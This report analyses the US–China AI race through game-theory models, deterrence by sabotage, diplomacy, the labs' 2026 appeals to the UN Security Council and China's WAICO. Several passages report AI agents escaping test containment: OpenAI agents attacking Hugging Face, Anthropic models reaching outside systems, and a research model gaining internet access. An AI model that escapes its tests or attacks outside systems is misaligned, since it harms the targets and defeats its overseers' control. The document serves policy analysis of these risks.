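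Warning officials about the dangers of AI may therefore change very little if they also believe that losing the race means permanent subjection. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

The first row of the table describes a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt. Both countries prefer shared restraint, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will, because it gains 0.5 from joint restraint and loses 4.5 if it holds back alone.

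### How hostility adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team that takes more precautions is less likely to win, but also less likely to cause a disaster if it wins. At a safety level of 0.8, for example, the winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

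The model includes a measure of hostility called "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who builds safe AI. At 1, it considers a rival's success just as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is:

1 − μ/(e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The chance of disaster is zero if μ is at least e × n. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 1, the chance is 50%, and halving their enmity reduces it to zero. With five teams, halving enmity only reduces the chance from 80% to 60%. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would therefore help less if many labs were still competing fiercely.

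Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two fully hostile teams and μ at 2, the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each team knows both. A team has more reason to cut corners on safety when it sees a rival close behind than when it doesn't know where it stands.

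This result is awkward for diplomats, who usually assume that openness is good. It suggests that two countries should be more careful about sharing how far ahead they are than about sharing safety methods. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The model also leaves out most of what diplomacy is for, because its teams can't agree to stop or punish a team that breaks its word.

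### When would both countries rather hold back?

Abraham and colleagues give the clearest condition for when a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI. One of them is certain to build it, and being first is worth A while being second is worth B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

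(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If only one country accelerates, x is the other country's chance of still coming first. The left side of the formula is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning. Accelerating is then worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the expected harm from the shared risk is less than 20, both countries accelerate whatever the other does. If it is more than 20, they are in a trust dilemma, and joint restraint is stable once they reach it.

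Even then, a joint race is also stable, however dangerous it is. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country creates the whole risk, so a country that joins a rival already accelerating adds no danger and improves its own chance of winning. The result is more hopeful in the worked example at W = 10 with the higher risks, because there the second racer triples the chance of a catastrophe. Which assumption is more realistic depends on where the danger comes from. If the first superintelligence escapes human control, it may hardly matter how many others were on the way. But if the danger comes from rushing, a second racer makes it worse by putting pressure on the first.

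Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. They find that cooperation is easier when AGI seems far away, because the prize for winning matters less than the income along the way. But this works only if restraint is profitable in the meantime. At the moment, a lab that releases better models faster usually earns more, so a country that held back alone would lose money even if AGI never came. Each country could discourage the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response, but both would need a way to detect cheating.

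People who reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race usually dispute how good it would be to win alone. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two main assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and want to survive. They argue that these same assumptions give governments strong reasons not to race. A rival that expects to lose everything may attack before the project is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's military would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. And the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

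Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. In the worked example, the threshold was 90%. Both games are trust dilemmas, and their thresholds differ only because of the payoffs chosen for them.

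The third danger, concentrated power, may also deter leaders less than it should. A president who would control the superintelligence might not see that power as a drawback. This weakens the claim that racing is against a country's interests, because leaders decide whether to race, and their interests can differ from the country's.

*The Manhattan Trap* also includes an example in which racing makes sense. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. But an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the decision. Even imperfect verification, which later negotiations would have to provide, could therefore be very valuable.

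Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show more precisely which belief has to change. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and adjust the payoffs as they go through their arguments. The table gives the payoffs for one country:

| After this argument | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
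| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each government's choice depends only on how it ranks the outcomes, not on the size of the payoffs. The first argument lowers the payoff from a joint race but leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. Racing remains the better choice whatever the other side does until governments doubt that the winner would dominate. As in the worked example, they keep racing more because they believe in that dominance than because they underestimate the danger. The payoffs restate the arguments and can't prove them, so the table is only as convincing as the case against dominance.

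*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, disputes the idea that each side must race whatever the other does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND publication, finds that shared risks that build up could create conditions for cooperation.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when pausing would be in a country's own interest. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses to make its AI safe and still wins has none. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and the harm from a catastrophe is C.

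For two equally capable countries, their formulas give these results:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty about the technology | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes 70%, little uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

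The first threshold comes from this formula:

C = w × (1 − e^(−B)) × L / (1 − s) − 1

w is the winner's advantage, L is the chance of losing if both countries make the same choice, and s is the safety level of a racing country, here 0.85. B is the boost from racing, which is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With w at 1, L at 0.5 and B at 1.5, the answer is about 1.6.

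The worked example fits this pattern. On the scale of Roussel and colleagues, its catastrophe scores 4.5 when W is 10, which is high enough for a country to pause if its rival does. When W is 50, the same catastrophe scores 0.5, because the gap between winning and losing is much larger. Anyone who considers human extinction at least nine times as bad as winning would be good should pause even if the rival races.

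That is a surprisingly strong case for restraint, but it depends on favorable assumptions about pausing. In this model, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and does so with no risk. A real moratorium would be less attractive, because the country would go without superintelligence for years and might still face dangers when it resumed development.

Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so the three papers' similar conclusions are not independent. Two of the moratorium paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Their formulas are easy to check, but readers who dislike the conclusion have most reason to question the assumption that a pause would be perfectly safe.

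### Does a lead make it easier to be careful?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of AI was a reason to race. Like supporters of chip controls, he thought that a leading country could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on safety, and could negotiate from a position of strength.

The model of Roussel and colleagues partly supports him. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. It should pause even if its rival races, as long as C is above about 1.4. The country behind should keep racing even if the leader pauses, unless C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A larger American lead could make Washington more willing to be careful and Beijing less so, which would make an agreement between them harder to reach.

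Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would neither go to war to prevent its defeat nor refuse the American terms. He also assumed that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race uses up the time for safety research that it was supposed to save. If racing makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. More capable AI could do some of the safety research, but a country in a race will be tempted to use it to build better models instead.

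Others think that going faster could make relations between countries more stable. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues this in the collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors disagree about whether the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous. If the uncertain period is more dangerous, that is one reason to get through it quickly. But the uncertainty might not end when AGI arrives. Governments could still be unsure how powerful a rival's AGI was, and they would have more to fear from guessing wrong.

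Making it less dangerous to lose the race may be a better way to reduce the fear of losing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, partly by developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In the worked example, this lowers W without requiring Beijing's agreement. However, it has its own security dilemma, because China could see preparations to counter its weapons as preparations to attack.

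### Could threats of sabotage prevent a race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a situation in which countries hold back because they expect rivals to sabotage any bid for superintelligence. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government worried about a rival's project could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. The three say they are describing incentives countries already have and are not calling for attacks.

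Sabotage works as a deterrent mainly because it could lead to war. Without that risk, the threat may be too weak to stop a government that expects to gain dominance. In the worked example with W at 50 and the lower risks, racing alone is worth 42.5 and shared restraint is worth 5. If sabotage stops nine projects out of ten and returns both countries to shared restraint, racing is still worth 8.75, so a country should race. If there is also a 5% chance that the conflict escalates into a war worth −100 to each side, racing is worth only 3.3 and the country should hold back.

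Sabotage can delay a rival's program. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued its program. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to only delay AI development too, because attacks on data centers can't stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Eventually, a country might need so little computing power that its rivals couldn't find the project.

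They also worry that labs could become so good at blocking hacking and covert sabotage that governments would have only missiles left. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a superintelligence there. Deterrence also requires every leader to understand the threat in advance, and there may always be one who doesn't. Still, they think the delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer, and they are undecided about whether deterrence is worth the risk. Other critics are more dismissive. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

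A country might also launch a "preventive" attack, without having threatened one, to stop a danger that is still some way off. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is bound to create this risk unless the rival fails to understand what superintelligence could do, is unaware of the project or thinks it can win. They suggest that a rival might prefer a limited attack, perhaps with conventional weapons or hacking, because it could hope to avoid nuclear retaliation. That hope could make an attack more likely.

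Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a leader would attack a data center. They argue that many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one risking nuclear war over a data center that seems harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also note that a race would increase tension over Taiwan.

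The United States has faced a similar decision about China before. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities before China could test its first bomb, and they sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, even though China was much weaker and did not yet have nuclear weapons. China tested its bomb in October 1964. An attack on Chinese data centers today would be far more dangerous, but the officials of 1964 also had less reason to attack, because they didn't believe that one Chinese bomb would let Beijing dominate the world.

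### What have governments actually done?

American officials cite the race as a reason not to slow down, as Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson did when they answered Dario Amodei in September 2026. Their answers show how they justify their position, but are weaker evidence of why they hold it, because both also dislike regulation and might have refused to slow down even if China had no AI labs.

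The race has also made it politically risky to work with Chinese experts. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at an event on Capitol Hill and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. According to Transformer, conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. An ambitious politician could reasonably conclude that it was safer to avoid the subject.

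Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote at the time that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". But about a week after Sanders's event, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two countries were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. He evidently thought the United States could hold talks while still trying to win the race.

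The most specific evidence on the Chinese side is a complaint Samm Sacks heard at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, that Trump's AI Action Plan had made it harder to argue for safety guardrails in China. This is plausible, because people who call for caution are easy to portray as naive when a rival has just announced that it wants global dominance. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI similarly told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

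But the complaint is one participant's remark, which Sacks passed on to a journalist. The participant may also have had a reason to blame Washington for a lack of progress in Beijing. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI, so the Action Plan didn't stop China from making diplomatic offers. The plan might still have made Chinese officials less willing to accept limits on their own labs, but outsiders would find that much harder to see.

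Polls provide little evidence of how describing AI development as a race affects public opinion. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey for the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% said that AI threatened humanity's future. Neither figure shows how many people would still want to wait if they expected China to go ahead. To measure that, a pollster could tell a random half of the respondents that China was racing and then ask everyone the same question. Officials might still react differently from the public.

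Roussel and colleagues take the polls, the Bletchley summit and the creation of government safety institutes as signs that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI. The timing fits, but it is only a correlation, and their list of government actions ends in 2024. Trump revoked one of those actions, Biden's executive order on AI, on his first day back in office.

The lack of formal talks on AI risk in 2025 is the most obvious evidence that the race narrative hurts cooperation, but it has the same problem, because the change of president may also have contributed to it.

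Biden's officials worried more about losing a race to AGI than several of Trump's advisers did, yet they sought talks with China, while Trump's team showed little interest until Mythos alarmed it. This is a good reason to doubt that fear of losing the race prevents dialogue, although the two administrations differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the matter.

Both administrations were prepared to give up little. Biden's officials refused to discuss chip controls in Geneva, and neither administration offered to limit American labs in return for limits on Chinese ones. The games predict that fear of losing should matter for concessions like these. Even a country determined to win has reason to talk, because it gives up almost nothing by talking and might learn something useful, but it could lose the race if it held back a lab.

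## What happens when AI labs take part in diplomacy themselves?

AI labs give diplomats knowledge they can't easily get elsewhere, but the labs also have a commercial interest in what the diplomats decide. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards, and the US government opposed such safeguards at the same meeting. Both men had also begun to call for slower AI development, eight months after one of them dismissed the idea as unworkable.

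### The Security Council session

France held the UN Security Council's presidency in September and convened the meeting on the 23rd. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first session specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In the summer's worst known incident, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and taken about 17,600 actions over five days while attacking Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face both spoke at the meeting on behalf of their companies.

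The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) lists four briefers, none from a Chinese lab. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

| Speaker | Main requests | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licenses and compulsory insurance for frontier AI, with proof of safety before training and release | Runs no frontier lab, but is working on a safer kind of AI |
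| Altman | Fast, shared reporting of incidents | Sells closed models |
| Amodei | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways to verify promises, then a global alert system | Sells closed models |
| Delangue | Less concentration of AI in a few companies and countries | Hosts open models |

Amodei wanted governments to start with limits that every country could accept and build on them to reach harder ones. Delangue said that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead, as Roytburg reports.

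Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected the main request. He said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted open-source models and warned against a technological "us-vs.-them clique". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta broke with the other chief executives in an interview with NBC News that week.

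Altman and Amodei both asked for something like the US–China incident channel at the session, but their public testimony probably didn't produce it, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's team had proposed one to the Chinese a few days earlier. The labs may have suggested it in private before then.

### How the labs came to ask for a slowdown

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that somebody will follow it, and that if companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on because nobody could make them stop.

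That spring, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. That month he also joined Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in calling for laws to stop people from using AI to create biological weapons. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* quotes their claim that AI systems already "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions.

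On September 12, Amodei changed his position on the speed of AI development. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he wrote in an essay quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Altman agreed within hours. OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns the same month.

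The labs were also under pressure from their own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, quit Anthropic a few days earlier and accused them of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government over the risks. The Hugging Face attack gave Amodei a good reason to change his mind, but agreeing with worried employees in his essay also helped him retain them.

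He changed his mind about speed much more than about China. He wanted democracies to agree on safety standards with each other and to coordinate with authoritarian governments. On the same day, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, urged Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Beijing would have good reason to read the two requests together as a proposal to keep American labs in the lead.

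The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a commentary on Amodei's plans from June, makes the related objection that countries are more likely to accept rules as legitimate if they helped write them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency worked with rivals as well as friends. But the commentary concedes that biology and hacking are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Talks on checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. That is a problem for Amodei's idea of starting with a ban on biological weapons. Every government could easily sign one, since the convention already forbids the weapons, but that wouldn't make the next step, verification, any easier.

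### Does one lab's pause show that labs can stop?

OpenAI has paused some of its work at least twice. In August 2026, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). During this second pause, Altman told the Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would do so again.

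In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio denied that the labs were trapped in the race. He said the race "is the product of choices" and that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to do so. He added that nobody should count on them to slow down.

OpenAI's pauses support him on the narrow point that a frontier lab can stop its most important work for more than a week without collapsing or losing its competitive position. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world.

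But the pauses were very short. At METR's current doubling time, a rival that keeps working for 11 days gets only about 7% ahead in the length of tasks its models can complete. Nobody has tested the claim that matters for diplomacy, that no lab can hold back for long while others continue. OpenAI also paused to fix its own containment, which is a different decision from letting rivals get ahead because the whole field is moving too fast.

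*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, describes how labs could pause together. A lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would stop the relevant work and tell the other labs, which would stop similar work too. They would all resume only after adding enough safeguards. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between labs, a shared auditor or the law. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

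OpenAI carried out only the first part of this scheme. There is no public sign that other labs paused with it. Any that wanted to might have had legal worries, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. A government could remove that obstacle by ordering or authorizing the pause, so even a voluntary slowdown would probably need help from Washington. Kratsios's speech suggests that this help won't come soon.

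Amodei's promise to the Council was also hard to check. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure its releases were safe, but the company decides what is necessary. The promise also concerns what Anthropic releases, but a model can escape from a test before its release, as OpenAI's agents did.

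### Experts with something to sell

Diplomats need the labs because the labs know things governments don't. The United States and China have promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents but haven't publicly said what counts as serious. To write a useful definition, officials would have to know how often agents leave their test environments and how quickly engineers notice. Anthropic disclosed four cases from the summer in which its models reached other organizations' real systems during tests, a list officials could hardly have compiled without the company.

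Anthropic provided another example on December 4, 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in ability. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. China's draft export controls use 10^26 operations as one of their thresholds. If Kaplan is right, an international agreement that covered only models above that threshold would miss most of Anthropic's recent models, including some that were the best in the world when they came out.

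Negotiators should want to know this before they choose a threshold. But they have to rely on Anthropic's own account, and the company has an interest in how governments measure AI. A rule based on what models can do requires a lot of testing, and Anthropic has more practice at that than most of its competitors.

Roytburg argues more broadly that the safety regime Altman and Amodei want, with extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace, would be easiest for a few rich companies to comply with. If the required tests cost $50 million a year, OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford them, but they would have taken almost half of Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

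A second problem with open-weight models is that nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas the maker of a closed model can switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw their models would therefore ban open weights in practice. Such a rule might be wise for a model that can attack banks, but it would also remove OpenAI and Anthropic's cheapest competition, most of it Chinese. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

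The labs reply that they are asking for limits on themselves. Altman and Amodei both told the Council that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. Amodei has offered outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees and the freedom to report incidents. Altman also promised evaluators access. Heck's proposed law would let the government block an unsafe model, including one of Anthropic's.

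The labs' offer of access is better evidence of good faith than their request for limits. Access requires them to give up some secrecy and gives outsiders a chance to find false claims, while a company near the top can gain from a rule that slows everyone equally. Bengio's testimony helps the labs more than their own does. He has no frontier model to sell, he told ambassadors that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' behavior, and he asked for stricter rules than either chief executive did. Diplomats can therefore believe the labs about the danger but seek advice on the rules from others.

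### When a lab and its government disagree

American labs don't speak for the US government, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had shown earlier in the year. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons.

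On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued on March 9. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

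The Pentagon said it had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out. On that account, the dispute was over who should set the limits, and there is a reasonable case that elected governments should do so for their own weapons. But the government had not written the limit in a form that satisfied Anthropic, and it punished the company for insisting. Nine months later, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, which is close to one of the limits Anthropic had wanted.

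Competition between labs weakened Anthropic's position. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said contained similar restrictions. A foreign diplomat could conclude that one lab's refusal is weak evidence of what the American military will do, because another lab may take the contract.

The dispute also makes it harder for a suspicious Chinese official to dismiss Anthropic as a front for the US government. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March and contradicted the White House at the UN in September, which shows some independence, though it still can't commit the United States to anything.

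### What have Chinese labs signed?

Chinese labs have signed safety promises much like the American ones, though few have done so abroad. In May 2024, Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The signatories promised to publish how they would judge severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below limits they had set. Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government did not join the summit's declaration.

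That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments from an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to test their models and set up safety teams, but made no equivalent of the Seoul pledge to stop.

All of these promises are voluntary, and Z.ai's recent plans are a fair test of them. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, promising to define intolerable risks, and now wants its next model to train itself. If it publishes the conditions under which it would halt that work, it will have acted on its promise.

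Chinese executives have less freedom than Amodei to argue with their government in public. After state-backed media called his warnings fearmongering, any Chinese lab chief who publicly agreed with him would have been contradicting those outlets. Silence from Chinese labs is therefore poor evidence that they aren't worried.

### Do unofficial talks influence official ones?

People from the labs can speak more freely in Track 2 talks, or in Track 1.5 talks, which officials also attend in a private capacity. The *Financial Times* reported in *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety* (Murgia, 2024) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian lab Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The White House and the Chinese government knew about the meetings. The Chinese side included scholars from Tsinghua University, but ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu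 did not take part. Talking to academics rather than competitors made the conversation easier for the labs, but it limited what the talks could achieve because the academics had no frontier model development of their own to slow down.

Scientists have gone further on paper. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Two months later, Chinese officials in Geneva treated runaway AI as almost theoretical, so any influence the Chinese scientists had on their government hadn't yet reached that delegation.

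The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is the most likely case of unofficial talks influencing governments. Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing AI and national security for years before Biden and Xi agreed on the sentence. In 2020, the heads of the two sides, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published a joint essay on the dangers of military AI. The officials who negotiated the sentence therefore had earlier work to draw on. But the Biden administration had its own reasons to want the promise, and nobody has published evidence that the unofficial talks changed either government's mind.

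The Cold War offers a clearer case. From 1964, American scientists at the unofficial Pugwash conferences tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier rejected the argument in 1967, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. Historians give the scientists some of the credit, partly because several Soviet participants had access to their country's leaders.

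Chinese participants like Fu Ying and Yao have connections of that kind. People in the American AI industry also have access, and in the spring of 2026 they were advising the White House to seek deals with Beijing on specific risks. The governments instead chose a broad dialogue and an incident channel, with no public definition of an incident. Engineers from the labs could help draft that definition in unofficial talks, provided the Chinese labs also attend this time.

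## How do other countries respond to the rivalry?

Most governments want AI from both the United States and China, along with some assurance that it won't cause a disaster. Few have labs near the frontier, so they can do little to slow the competition themselves. So far they have had more success getting promises from American labs than from Washington or Beijing. The European Union also has the legal power to punish labs that sell there.

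### What Washington offers

The Trump administration sells American chips, models and software abroad through the American SI Exports Program, in which "SI" means AI in general. In November 2026, the Commerce Department picked the first 33 groups of companies to take part (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Each group had to offer a complete package, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. American diplomats will show foreign buyers a "menu" of these packages, and the chosen sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. In August, the State Department launched a separate program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

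In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. For example, Washington could help only buyers that protect their data centers against theft of model weights.

Some countries get chips much more easily than others. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips. In the same month, the department's new rule on foreign data centers introduced license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason as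 a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the chips might end up with Chinese companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to more chips.

American companies in those five countries don't need the new license if they meet certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company could build a data center in Jakarta without a license, while an Indonesian company would have to apply for one. That makes it easier for Indonesia to rent computing power from American companies than to own it.

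### What China offers

China's most attractive offer to other countries is probably its open-weight models. A government can download one, run it on its own computers, adapt it to local languages and keep using it if relations with China worsen. It could lose access to a closed American model, as Anthropic's customers did in June when the US government forced the company to withdraw two models. But governments still need chips to run Chinese models, and many countries will want to buy the chips from Nvidia.

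China also offers membership in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its 29 founding members signed the agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. They include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and reports that 10 members are African and 12 are Asian.

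The founding agreement makes WAICO an independent organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its members promise to respect the purposes of the UN Charter, consult one another widely and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua mentions no limits on models and no power to inspect labs. By that description, WAICO is much more like a development organization than a safety regulator. The clearest practical benefit of joining so far is the easier terms members would get under China's export controls, which are still only a draft.

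Xi called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" couldn't govern AI. His endorsement was useful to China, although WAICO is not part of the UN.

Countries can join the China-backed WAICO and still work with Western governments on AI. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the launch that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Two months later, he signed a call organized by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models.

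### Can safety rules keep poorer countries behind?

Pakistan has objected at the UN that safety measures can become a way to deny technology to poorer countries. The objection is serious because the countries that decide which AI is too dangerous to share also profit from selling it. Even a safety rule written in good faith could leave poorer countries dependent on foreign suppliers, as the new American licenses may do in Indonesia.

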